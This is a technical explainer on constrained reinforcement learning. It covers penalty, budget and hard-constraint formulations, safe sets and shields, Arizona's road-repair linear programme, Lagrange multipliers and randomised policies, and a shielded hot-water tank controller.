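# Constrained reinforcement learning: minimising cost among safe actions

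## The problem: stay safe first, then keep the cost low

Constrained reinforcement learning is a part of machine learning in which controllers learn from experience and must respect limits. The limits usually concern safety, and within them the controller often minimises a running cost such as electricity, fuel, wear or time. The methods come from both control engineering and computer science, and people have tried them on robots, cars, medical treatment and language models.

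A vaccine refrigerator is a small example of the problem. Its temperature has to stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius, because doses that freeze or warm up can spoil. Within that range, 4 degrees is as good as 7. The compressor uses the least electricity when the temperature sits just under 8 degrees, but then leaving the door open too long can ruin the stock. Since saving electricity means running closer to the limit, the controller needs a precise account of how close it can go.

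The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice that came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of states s (here the temperature and the hour), actions a (compressor on or off), the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. If the reward is minus the electricity used, more reward means a lower bill. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action for each state, possibly at random. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

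G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, J(π).

A computer can work out that policy directly if all the probabilities are known. In reinforcement learning they aren't, so a learner, or agent, improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards and next states. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state.

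Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of those actions may be harmful. Even after training, the standard method does not guarantee that the agent will never choose a harmful action.

### Penalty, budget and hard constraint

People who want a "safe" learner may have any of three mathematical problems in mind, and the solutions differ. Let c(s, a) ≥ 0 measure the violation in one step, for instance the number of degrees by which the refrigerator is outside its band. (The literature calls c the "cost", which is unfortunate when the electricity bill is a cost too.)

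The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − w · c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

E[…] is the expected value, the average over all the ways a run can turn out, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. This is an ordinary MDP with a different reward, so every standard algorithm works on it. But the optimal policy will still take an unsafe action if the saving is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose that the penalty for ruined stock is 1,000 points, and that resting the compressor for another hour saves 1 point but ruins the stock once in 2,000 times. The expected penalty is half a point, so the optimal policy takes the risk. A penalty of 10,000 points would prevent this, but the policy would still take a risk that saved 1 point and ruined the stock once in 20,000 times.

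Where nothing is left to chance, a finite penalty can be enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, considered a deterministic MDP in which a failed system stays failed and receives −C at every later step. Assume that once failure has become inevitable, it arrives within H steps. An unsafe action can then earn at most the highest reward R for H steps and −C from then on, whereas a safe action allows the agent to earn at least the lowest reward L for ever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives the condition

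C > (R − L) / γᴴ − R

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any C above about 0.11 makes every safe action better than every unsafe one. This threshold is surprisingly small, but it depends on H being bounded and the environment being deterministic.

Choosing the weight is awkward in other ways. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an optimisation problem, without states or time, in which no weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. If we minimise cos x + w sin x instead, any weight below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, which is well inside the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. *Position* also raises a problem of accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes the safety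 requirement but can pass for routine tuning. In experiments in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on visual input, a learner with a fixed penalty reached some compromise between reward and violations, with no guarantee of staying under the limit.

A constrained MDP keeps the two quantities apart and puts a budget d on one of them:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

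The designer now states the limit directly, in its own units, and linear programming finds the exact optimum for models of moderate size. A budget suits harms that add up and average out, such as wear or pollution. It suits the refrigerator badly, because individual runs can exceed the limit as long as the average over runs complies.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 per run that has no violations in 90 runs out of 100 and a total of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10, well within budget, although one run in ten reaches four times the limit. Trained policies can behave like this too. On one simulated navigation task with the same budget, a standard algorithm averaged 19 per run, while the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139.

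The usual budget also averages violations within a run. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that this budget applies only from the starting state, so low violations early on can offset high ones later. A policy may therefore enter a state from which expected violations are unacceptably high and still meet the budget.

A hard constraint allows no averaging at all. With F for the set of failure states, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write it as

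maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to Pr( sₜ is outside F at every step t ) = 1

The reward is still an average, but safety has to hold at every step of every run. This is formally the same as setting a budget of zero for average violations, since violations cannot be negative and their average is zero only if they almost surely never occur. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this equivalence to apply budget algorithms to hard constraints, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable". However, the equivalence holds only when the budget is met exactly, so an algorithm that gets close to zero still has some failures.

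Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Intermediate versions include a limit on the expected violation at each step and a limit on the probability of ever failing, which matters when no action is perfectly safe.

### The safe set and safe actions

A hard constraint must hold at every future step, but a controller has to choose an action now. It must therefore avoid actions that make a later failure unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake while it still has room to stop.

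*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car approaching a fixed obstacle, which can equally be a cliff edge. The state consists of the distance d to the edge and the speed v. The brakes can reduce the speed by at most 10 metres per second each second, so the car needs v²/20 metres to stop. That is 5 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second, 20 metres at 20, and 45 metres at 30. Failure means going over the edge. A car that is 15 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second has not failed yet, but it will go over whatever the driver does. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, and Könighofer and colleagues call it dangerous.

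The safe set excludes these states and contains only those from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does within the model. For the car, it contains every state with d ≥ v²/20. In general, it is the largest set Ω of non-failure states in which every state has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in Ω.

A rule that covers only the near future does not reliably keep a controller safe. Yang and colleagues gave a controller a rule that covered only the next few steps, each a tenth of a second long, and it crashed from some starting points at which it could still have stopped. It put off braking because braking counted as effort and the edge was further away than the rule covered.

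A safe action is one that is certain, within the model, to lead to a state in the safe set:

A(s) = { a : every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 lies in Ω }

The car is 21 metres from the edge, moving at 20 metres per second, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. If it coasts for one step, it will be 19 metres from the edge, still moving at 20 metres per second, and will need 20 metres to stop. Coasting is therefore unsafe, even though the fall is still about a second away. If it brakes fully, it will be 19 metres from the edge, moving at 19 metres per second, and will need about 18 metres to stop, so full braking is safe.

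This definition replaces a condition on the infinite future with a check on a single action. Oh and colleagues prove that, for a system that starts in the safe set, the policies that use only safe actions form the largest class that satisfies the hard constraint. Most of the work is then computing Ω, which a program can sometimes do in advance. A component that uses the computed Ω to restrict a learner to safe actions is called a shield.

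All of this depends on the model. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 5 metres per second per second, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The safe set computed for a dry road then includes states from which the car can't avoid going over the cliff, and a shield built on that set would let the car enter them.

### What makes an objective secondary

Cost comes back in once the safe actions have settled which policies are admissible. A secondary objective ranks those policies and no others:

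choose the π with the highest J(π) among the safe policies

In the car example, the cost of a step is the square of the deceleration. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the car starts 50 metres from the edge at 20 metres per second. One safe policy coasts and then brakes fully for two seconds, which takes 20 steps at 100 points each, or 2,000 points. Another brakes at half strength from the start and stops after about 40 metres. It takes 40 steps at 25 points each, or 1,000 points, so it is the better policy. Never braking costs nothing, but that policy is excluded because the car goes over the edge, and it would still be excluded if braking cost a million times as much. In a problem with requirements, as Ramirez and colleagues put it, solutions that violate them are "inadmissible, regardless of their objective value".

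A closely related approach is lexicographic optimisation, which ranks objectives by priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as first finding the policies that are best for the top objective, then choosing among those by the next one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective then outranks a large gain in the second. If the first objective is to minimise the probability of failure, two policies will seldom tie exactly, so the electricity bill may never affect the choice. To avoid this, the 2022 definition includes a tolerance for each objective. A hard constraint avoids the problem by being pass or fail. A car that stops 10 metres from the edge ranks no higher for safety than one that stops 2 metres from it, so cost decides between them.

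The price of safety is the amount of the secondary objective that the constraint takes away:

price of safety = (highest J(π) among all policies) − (highest J(π) among safe policies)

For the car at 50 metres, the safety rule adds at most 1,000 points of cost, because the best policy without the rule has zero cost and half-strength braking, which is safe, costs 1,000. The rule adds nothing when the lowest-cost policy is already safe. When the rule allows a budget of violations, the added cost depends on the limit. In *HASARD*, an agent whose learning algorithm adjusted the penalty weight during training earned less reward under tighter limits on violations.

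A controller may also give up more than the rule requires because its designers have drawn the safe set too small. Yang and colleagues tried a braking rule that admits only states with d ≥ 0.5v², and they class it as too strong. At 20 metres per second, it requires a gap of 200 metres, ten times the stopping distance. Such a rule excludes many states from which the car could have stopped, along with any lower-cost policy that passes through them. The method causes this loss, so a better computation can recover it, whereas the price of safety as defined above remains however good the method is.

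The nine cases below are ordered roughly from systems with a small, explicit model, starting with Arizona's roads, to systems that nobody can model completely, ending with language models.

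## Arizona's roads: the cheapest repairs that meet a condition standard

In the mid-1970s the Arizona Department of Transportation decided to divide its road-repair money by calculation rather than by the opinions of its district staff. The department maintained 7,400 miles of highway, almost all of it asphalt. A consultant had largely finished the models by 1979, and the department first used them in 1980. Together they form a constrained MDP that minimises the repair bill while limiting the share of the network in poor condition.

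The Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) describes the system. Every year crews measured the roughness of each mile, in inches of bounce, and inspected 1,000 square feet of road at each milepost for cracks. The survey cost about $60,000, or $8 a mile. The state of a one-mile segment consisted of its roughness, its cracking, the growth in cracking since the last survey, and an index of how long its latest repair should last before the first crack. Sorting each into a few ranges and dropping the physically impossible combinations gave 120 states. The index had five ranges, but the department lacked the data to tell them apart and used only one, which left 24 states.

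There were 17 actions, the cheapest of which was routine maintenance alone. A seal coat cost 55 cents a square yard and recycling the pavement cost $6.30. For each state, engineers ruled out the actions that made no sense. The department then estimated the transition probabilities from its records of past repairs. It did this separately for nine categories of road (three levels of traffic in each of three climates), because traffic and weather affect how fast roads wear. In the Federal Highway Administration's illustration of these probabilities, 1,000 miles of road start in the same state and receive the same repair. A year later, 800 miles are in one state, 195 in another and 5 in a third.

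The managers' part was to set the standards. For roads outside the Interstate system these were:

| Vehicles a day | Smooth, at least | Rough, at most | Few cracks, at least | Many cracks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 50% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 60% | 15% | 70% | 20% |
| Over 10,000 | 80% | 5% | 80% | 10% |

"Smooth" means less than 165 inches of roughness per mile and "rough" means 256 or more. A road has few cracks if they cover less than 10 per cent of its surface, and many if they cover over 30 per cent. The figures roughly matched the condition of the network in 1980, so adopting them meant deciding to keep the roads from getting worse.

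The program produced a five-year plan that listed specific segments and repairs for the first year and only total costs for the last three. Engineers checked the plan before any work began. The design office received the list of segments without the computed repairs and worked out its own repairs, and the materials office then reconciled the two sets.

Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) report in *A Statewide Pavement Management System* that the system saved $14 million in fiscal year 1980–81, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving roads. They forecast savings of another $101 million over the following four years. Both figures rest on an estimate of what Arizona would have spent under the old method, since it had no second road network where it could keep using that method for comparison.

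Arizona has since changed its software twice. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006), in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, explain that the probabilistic tools were adequate for their original purpose, but the department now also wanted to plan maintenance and individual projects. The current system uses fixed deterioration curves and compares costs over a road's life, according to a guide from the Arizona Department of Transportation (2020). The older approach is still used elsewhere. In Georgia, *Data-driven pavement maintenance and rehabilitation strategies for GDOT's new state route prioritization* updated the state's transition probabilities from recent surveys to forecast repair needs.

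### The linear programme

With 24 states and up to 17 actions in each, there can be more than 10²⁹ ways to assign one action to every state, which is too many to try them all. Arizona instead used linear programming, according to *20/30 Hindsight* (Wang and Zaniewski, 1996), a retrospective on the system. A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables, and computers can solve very large ones quickly.

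In a simplified example, every road is either good or bad. A good road left alone turns bad within the year with probability 0.2. Treating it costs 4 and keeps it good. A bad road stays bad until someone repairs it, which costs 10 and makes it good the next year. At most 25 per cent of roads may be bad.

The trick is to look for frequencies instead of actions. Let x(s, a) be the share of the network that, in the long run, is in state s and receives action a each year. With k(s, a) for the price of the action and b for the budget, the problem is:

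minimise Σ x(s, a) k(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′

Σ x(s, a) = 1, with every x(s, a) ≥ 0

Σₐ x(bad, a) ≤ b

The first constraint is the flow equation. In a steady state, the share of roads in state s′ this year equals the share that arrives there from last year. Without this constraint, the cheapest solution would be to count every road as good and spend nothing.

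In the two-state network there are four variables: L for good roads left alone, T for good roads treated, W for bad roads left waiting and R for bad roads repaired. The programme becomes:

minimise 4T + 10R

subject to L + T + W + R = 1, R = 0.2L and W + R ≤ 0.25

Only repaired roads leave the bad state each year, and a fifth of the good roads left alone enter it, so the flow equation simplifies to R = 0.2L. The solution is L = 0.75, T = 0, W = 0.10 and R = 0.15, at a cost of 1.5 per road per year.

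To read off the policy, divide each frequency by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

Bad roads make up 25 per cent of all roads, and 15 per cent of all roads are both bad and under repair, so the policy repairs 60 per cent of bad roads each year and no good ones.

Arizona's standards fit the same form. For busy roads, the frequencies of the smooth states must add up to at least 0.80, and those of the rough states to at most 0.05. Similar limits apply to cracks. The real plan also had to meet the standards in each of its five years, starting from the roads' actual condition. This requires a separate set of frequencies for each year, with flow equations that link one year to the next.

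Bringing a network up to the standard can cost more than keeping it there. Suppose that 40 per cent of the roads in the two-state network are bad today and the standard applies from next year. By then, a fifth of the good roads, or 12 per cent of the network, will have turned bad. The department can therefore leave only 13 of the 40 per cent unrepaired and must repair the other 27 per cent now. That costs 2.7 per road in the first year and 1.5 a year afterwards.

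### What a stricter standard costs

A bad road costs nothing until someone repairs it, so the cheapest plan uses the whole allowance and keeps exactly a share b of the roads bad. The other 1 − b are good. If the department leaves them alone, a fifth of them turn bad each year and it has to repair as many, at 10 each:

cost = 10 × 0.2 × (1 − b) = 2(1 − b)

Keeping a road good in this way costs 2 a year on average, half the price of treatment. But it works only while there are enough bad roads to repair. This takes 0.2(1 − b) repairs a year, which can't exceed the share of roads that are bad, b, so b must be at least one sixth.

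Below one sixth, the department already repairs every bad road within the year, so R = b. The flow equation then allows only 5b good roads to go without treatment. The remaining 1 − 6b need it, at 4 each:

cost = 4(1 − 6b) + 10b = 4 − 14b

| Share of roads allowed to be bad | Cheapest policy | Cost per road per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Do nothing | 0 |
| 50% | Repair 20% of bad roads | 1.00 |
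| 25% | Repair 60% of bad roads | 1.50 |
| 16.7% | Repair all bad roads | 1.67 |
| 10% | Repair all bad roads, treat 44% of good ones | 2.60 |
| 0% | Treat all good roads | 4.00 |

Since doing nothing is free, the last column is also the price of safety at each standard.

The curve has a kink where one sixth of the roads are bad. Above that share, cutting the share of bad roads by one percentage point costs 0.02 per road, a rate of 2 per unit. Below it, the same cut costs 0.14, a rate of 14, because the department is already repairing every bad road and can improve the network only by protecting good ones. To lower the bad share by one point, it must treat another 6 per cent of the network, which costs 0.24 but saves 0.10 on repairs. Linear programmes always give curves made of straight pieces that get steeper as the limit tightens. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes (1991)*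 uses a linear programme to study more generally how the optimal cost and policy respond to changed parameters.

### The multiplier as a price

The slope of the curve is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ: the price put on each unit of the constrained quantity. Suppose that the legislature drops the standard and instead fines the department λ a year for each bad road. If β is the share of bad roads and the department treats no good ones, the repair bill is 2(1 − β), and the total is

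2(1 − β) + λβ = 2 + (λ − 2)β

At λ = 2 the last term vanishes, so the total is 2 whether the department repairs all the bad roads, 60 per cent of them or none. With a fine of 1.9, more bad roads mean a lower total, so the cheapest policy is to repair nothing and let every road go bad. With a fine of 2.1 it is cheapest to repair all the bad roads, and above 14 it is cheapest to treat every good road too. No fine makes the 60 per cent policy cheaper than all the others. Someone tuning the penalty weight by trial and error would see the share of bad roads jump from 100 per cent to one-sixth, without settling at the quarter that the 60 per cent policy produces.

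The right price still gives the right cost. For any λ, find the policy with the lowest value of

repair bill + λ(β − 0.25)

This minimum is a lower bound on the cost of meeting the standard, because the second term is zero or negative for any policy that complies. The bound is 0.75 at λ = 1, 1.5 at λ = 2 and about 1.42 at λ = 3. Its highest value, 1.5, equals the optimum of the linear programme. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that two problems related in this way have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

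Random choice closes the gap between the best lower bound and the true optimum. In the cosine problem from Ramirez and colleagues, where x must be a single angle, the bound is 0.5 but the optimum is about 0.87. Choosing 0 or 90 degrees with equal probability would make sin x and cos x both average 0.5, which meets the limit and attains the bound. A policy in an MDP can randomise in this way. The right multiplier is seldom known in advance, and the learners in the Safety Gym case adjust it from experience.

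### Why the best policy may need to randomise

If every bad road must receive the same action, the department must spend at least 1.67 per road to meet the 25 per cent standard. Repairing a randomly chosen 60 per cent of the bad roads meets the standard for a tenth less.

However, the amount of randomness is small. A linear programme has an optimal solution in which the number of positive variables is at most the number of independent equations and binding limits. The two-state network has three of these, namely the flow equation, the total and the standard. Each state needs one positive variable for its action, which leaves one more, so the policy mixes two actions in only one state. In general, each added limit adds at most one more action to the mix. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints (1989)* proves that limited randomisation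 is enough when the limits are on long-run averages. For the discounted case, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, found policies with no more random choices along any run than there are constraints.

For a network of thousands of miles, this policy means choosing 60 per cent of the bad roads to repair. It is less natural for a single bridge, because the owner would have to roll a die each year to decide whether to repair it. The owner can avoid this by keeping track of past bad spells. If the owner leaves the bridge bad for one year the first time and two years each of the next two times, then repeats the pattern, bad spells last 1⅔ years on average. Good spells average five years, so the bridge is bad a quarter of the time and costs 1.5 a year, as before.

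Some controllers should still be predictable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not change lanes at random. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, showed that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

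One of those problems is to find a tour that visits every town on a map once and returns home. Each town becomes a state and each road out of it an action, so a deterministic policy fixes one exit from every town. A route starts at home, and its score is the number of visits there, with a visit at step t discounted by γᵗ. With N towns, a complete tour comes home every N steps and scores 1/(1 − γᴺ). A shorter loop scores more, and a route that never returns scores 1. Among deterministic policies, the lowest score that is at least 1/(1 − γᴺ) therefore equals that number only if a complete tour exists. A random policy can reach the same score by mixing short loops with routes that never return, so solving the randomised version, which is easy, doesn't show whether there is a tour.

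McMahan found a way to get arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy in a reasonable time, for tasks of fixed length with a single limit. This problem had been open for nearly 25 years. The method minimises the constrained quantity while requiring a certain reward, rather than maximising reward within the limit. Each state includes the amount of reward still required. Along with an action, the policy assigns a required reward to every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of these amounts covers the current requirement. Rounding the amounts keeps the number of different values manageable. Since the rounding affects only the reward, the policy still stays within its limit. With two or more limits, even finding one deterministic policy that complies is NP-hard, and Arizona had four for every category of road. Its planners didn't need a deterministic policy,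 because they could split the roads in any one state between several repairs.

### When the plan stops looking optimal

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. Q-learning depends on this property, called Bellman's principle. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that the principle can fail when there is a budget.

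Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, go through Haviv's example. A run effectively begins with a coin toss. On heads, the system enters a region it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. On tails, the controller chooses between two other permanent regions. In one, the system earns $10 a step and spends at most 5 per cent of its time in bad states. In the other, it earns $20 a step and spends 10 per cent of its time in them. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent.

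Taking the $20 region would give an average of (20 + 10)/2 = 15 per cent, so the optimal policy has to take the $10 one. But once the coin has come up tails, the heads region can no longer be reached. A controller that started at this point would choose $20, because 10 per cent is well within the limit. The original plan still takes $10, giving up half the income to allow for a heads result that did not happen.

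Chong and colleagues show that the plan is still optimal for a changed problem. The heads branch uses more than its share of the allowance, which leaves a limit of 2 × 12.5 − 20 = 5 per cent on tails, and only the $10 region meets it. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they add an opposing example. A person must keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30 per cent and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. The optimal plan after a win is to squander everything, because a win is so rare that what follows it hardly affects the average.

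Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to each run separately. This prevents the squandering, but no policy can comply in the coin-toss example, since half the runs end up with 20 per cent bad time whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest placing limits only on the regions that a decision can affect. Arizona's arrangement was somewhat similar. The nine road categories work like separate regions, because a mountain road does not become a desert road. The department planned each category against its own standard, so poor roads in one could not use up the allowance of another.

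*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* takes a newer approach, limiting expected future violations after every possible history. Policies then need memory. In the paper's example, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability and passes through a shared third state, where an action earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of violation. The limit is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A policy that uses only the current state can never take the action, because doing so would break the limit in runs that began in the first state. A policy that remembers the starting state can take it in the half of runs that began in the second. Finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard in this setting, but an algorithm can efficiently compute nearly optimal policies with memory if small violations of the limits are acceptable.

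A hard constraint, such as the one on the hot-water tank in the next case, avoids this difficulty. It must hold on every branch, so a worse result on one branch can't be offset by a better result on another. The safe actions in a state are therefore the same however the system got there.

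## A hot-water tank: computing the safe actions, then learning the cheapest

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first shields for a learner, which controlled a simulated hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the controller must leave the valve alone for at least three seconds after opening or closing it. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know.

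They therefore know enough to keep the tank safe, but not enough to minimise its energy use. So a program computes the safe actions in advance from the known flow rates. A learner then tries those actions, measures the energy used, and finds the policy that uses the least.

Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them to enforce a few critical rules on circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Its example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may take account of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. The shield only ensures that the two roads never have green together, that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that both are red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. It changes the controller's output only when that output would break one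 of these rules.

### The safety rule and the model of the tank

Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so XX close means the valve is closed two steps from now. The symbols ∧ and → stand for "and" and "if … then". Each step is one second. The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

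A program can turn such a rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows a run step by step and records just enough to detect a violation. Here it must record how long the valve has been open or closed, which takes six states: one second, two seconds, and three or more seconds for each setting. Switching the valve after only one or two seconds leads to an error state, as does a level outside the limits.

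The shield also needs a model of the tank, which can be very coarse. This one rounds the level down to a whole litre, giving 100 possible levels from 0 to 99. With the valve open, the level can stay the same or rise by 1 or 2 litres in a second. With the valve closed, it can stay the same or fall by 1. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater. It must include every change in level possible in the real tank. It can also include impossible changes, but these may make the shield stricter than necessary.

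### Working backwards from failure

Combining the automaton with the model gives a game between the controller and an opponent. Each second, the controller sets the valve, and then the opponent picks any change in level that the model allows. The controller wins if the run never reaches the error state. The opponent represents the uncertain flows, so a controller that can beat every opponent is safe whatever the flows turn out to be.

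Of the game's 602 states, 600 combine one of the 100 levels with one of the six valve states. The other two are the error state and a "paradise" state for anything that the model rules out, such as a falling level while the valve is open. Reaching the paradise state counts as a win, because the shield only has to work for tanks that fit the model.

The safe set, which game theorists call the winning region, contains the states from which the controller can always win. To find it, the program starts from failure and collects the dangerous states in rounds:

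D₀ = { the error state }

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ and every state in which each action has a possible outcome in Dₖ

When a round adds nothing, the remaining states form the safe set. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

The tank is simple enough to work out by hand. If the valve closed one or two seconds ago, it can't open yet, so a level of 1 litre may fall to 0 in the next second whatever the controller does. Likewise, if the valve opened one or two seconds ago, it can't close yet, so a level of 98 or 99 litres may reach 100. The first round collects these six states.

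The second round goes back another second. If the valve has been closed for one second, a level of 2 may fall to 1 with a second still to wait. If it has been open for one second, a level of 96 or 97 may rise to 98 or 99. The third round adds nothing, because a second earlier the controller still had a choice. Apart from level 0, which already breaks the rule, only nine states are dangerous. The safe ones are:

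| Valve | Safe levels, in litres |
|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 1 to 95 |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1 to 97 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 |
| Closed for 1 second | 3 to 99 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 2 to 99 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 |

The safe actions follow from this table. Opening the valve can raise the level by 2 litres in the first second, and the highest safe level after one second is 95 litres, so the controller may open it at 93 litres or less. A direct calculation gives the same answer. With nothing flowing out, three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres, raising the level from 93 to 99. If the controller opened the valve at 94 litres, the tank could overflow before the controller was free to close it.

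When the tank is nearly empty, closing the valve is safe only at 4 litres or more, because it must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. A valve that is already closed can stay closed until the level drops to 1 litre, when the shield forces it open. It must then stay open until the level is back to 4 litres, which could take a long time if the outflow matches the inflow. Between 4 and 93 litres, the learner can switch the valve whenever three seconds have passed since the last switch.

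### Masking and overriding

The shield can restrict the learner by masking, where the learner picks from a list of safe actions, or by overriding, where the learner picks any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. As *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out, both kinds of shield come from the same computed strategy. They differ in how they fit into the learning algorithm.

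Masking works only if the algorithm can use such a list. In Q-learning, the list affects the updates as well as the choice of action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) restricts the term max Q(s′, a′) to actions that are safe in the next state. This matters for the tank, where every reward is minus the energy used. The learner never tries the forbidden actions, so their estimates keep their starting value. If that value is zero, a forbidden action appears to use less energy than any action the learner has tried, and an unrestricted maximum carries this error into the estimates for earlier states.

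Overriding works with any algorithm and even with a finished policy, so engineers can add a shield after training, as the next case describes. The difficulty is deciding what the learner should record after an override. Suppose the level is 95 litres and the learner chooses to open the valve. The shield keeps it closed, and the heater uses 3 units of energy. The learner can record −3 for keeping the valve closed, but it also needs a value for opening it, the action it chose.

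Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The learner can record a punishment for opening the valve, say −50, and learn to avoid it. Or it can record −3 here as well, and so learn to treat "open" at 95 litres as equivalent to "stay closed". That does no harm while the shield is running, but the policy could flood the room if someone removed the shield. Punishments don't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions either, so with both methods the shield must stay in place after training.

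An overriding shield also needs a way to choose the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. The learner can then update its estimates for several actions after one step. Ranking helps a robot that can move in four directions, but is of little use for a valve with two settings.

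### Why the shield works

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that their shield is correct, restricts the learner as little as possible, and preserves the learner's convergence to an optimal policy.

Every state in the safe set has at least one safe action, and the shield allows no others, so the next state is also in the safe set, and the same is true at every later step. The controller therefore never breaks the rule or runs out of safe actions, however little the learner has learned. This guarantee holds if the tank starts in the safe set, the model includes everything the real tank can do, and the sensors measure the level correctly.

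To see why the shield is minimally restrictive, suppose it forbids some action. After that action, the opponent in the game can force a violation within a finite time, using only changes that the model allows. Now consider a tank in which every change the model allows has positive probability. The history so far is possible in that tank, and the forbidden action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the controller did next. Any shield that must be safe for every tank fitting the model therefore has to forbid the action too.

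The shield is thus most permissive only relative to the model. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 95 litres is safe, because the level can reach at most 99.5 litres in three seconds, but the shield still forbids it. In this case, a better measurement of the inflow would allow the learner more actions.

The convergence argument treats the environment and the shield together as one larger MDP, whose states include the state of the shield. Any algorithm that converges to the best policy on ordinary MDPs also does so on this one. The learner must be able to observe the shield's state, which for the tank includes the time since the valve last switched. Otherwise the same command would sometimes work and sometimes be overridden, and the learner could not predict which. The rule for choosing replacement actions may be random but must not change during training.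 The argument therefore does not cover a shield that is updated from new data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It also does not cover many algorithms based on neural networks, which have no general guarantee of convergence even without a shield.

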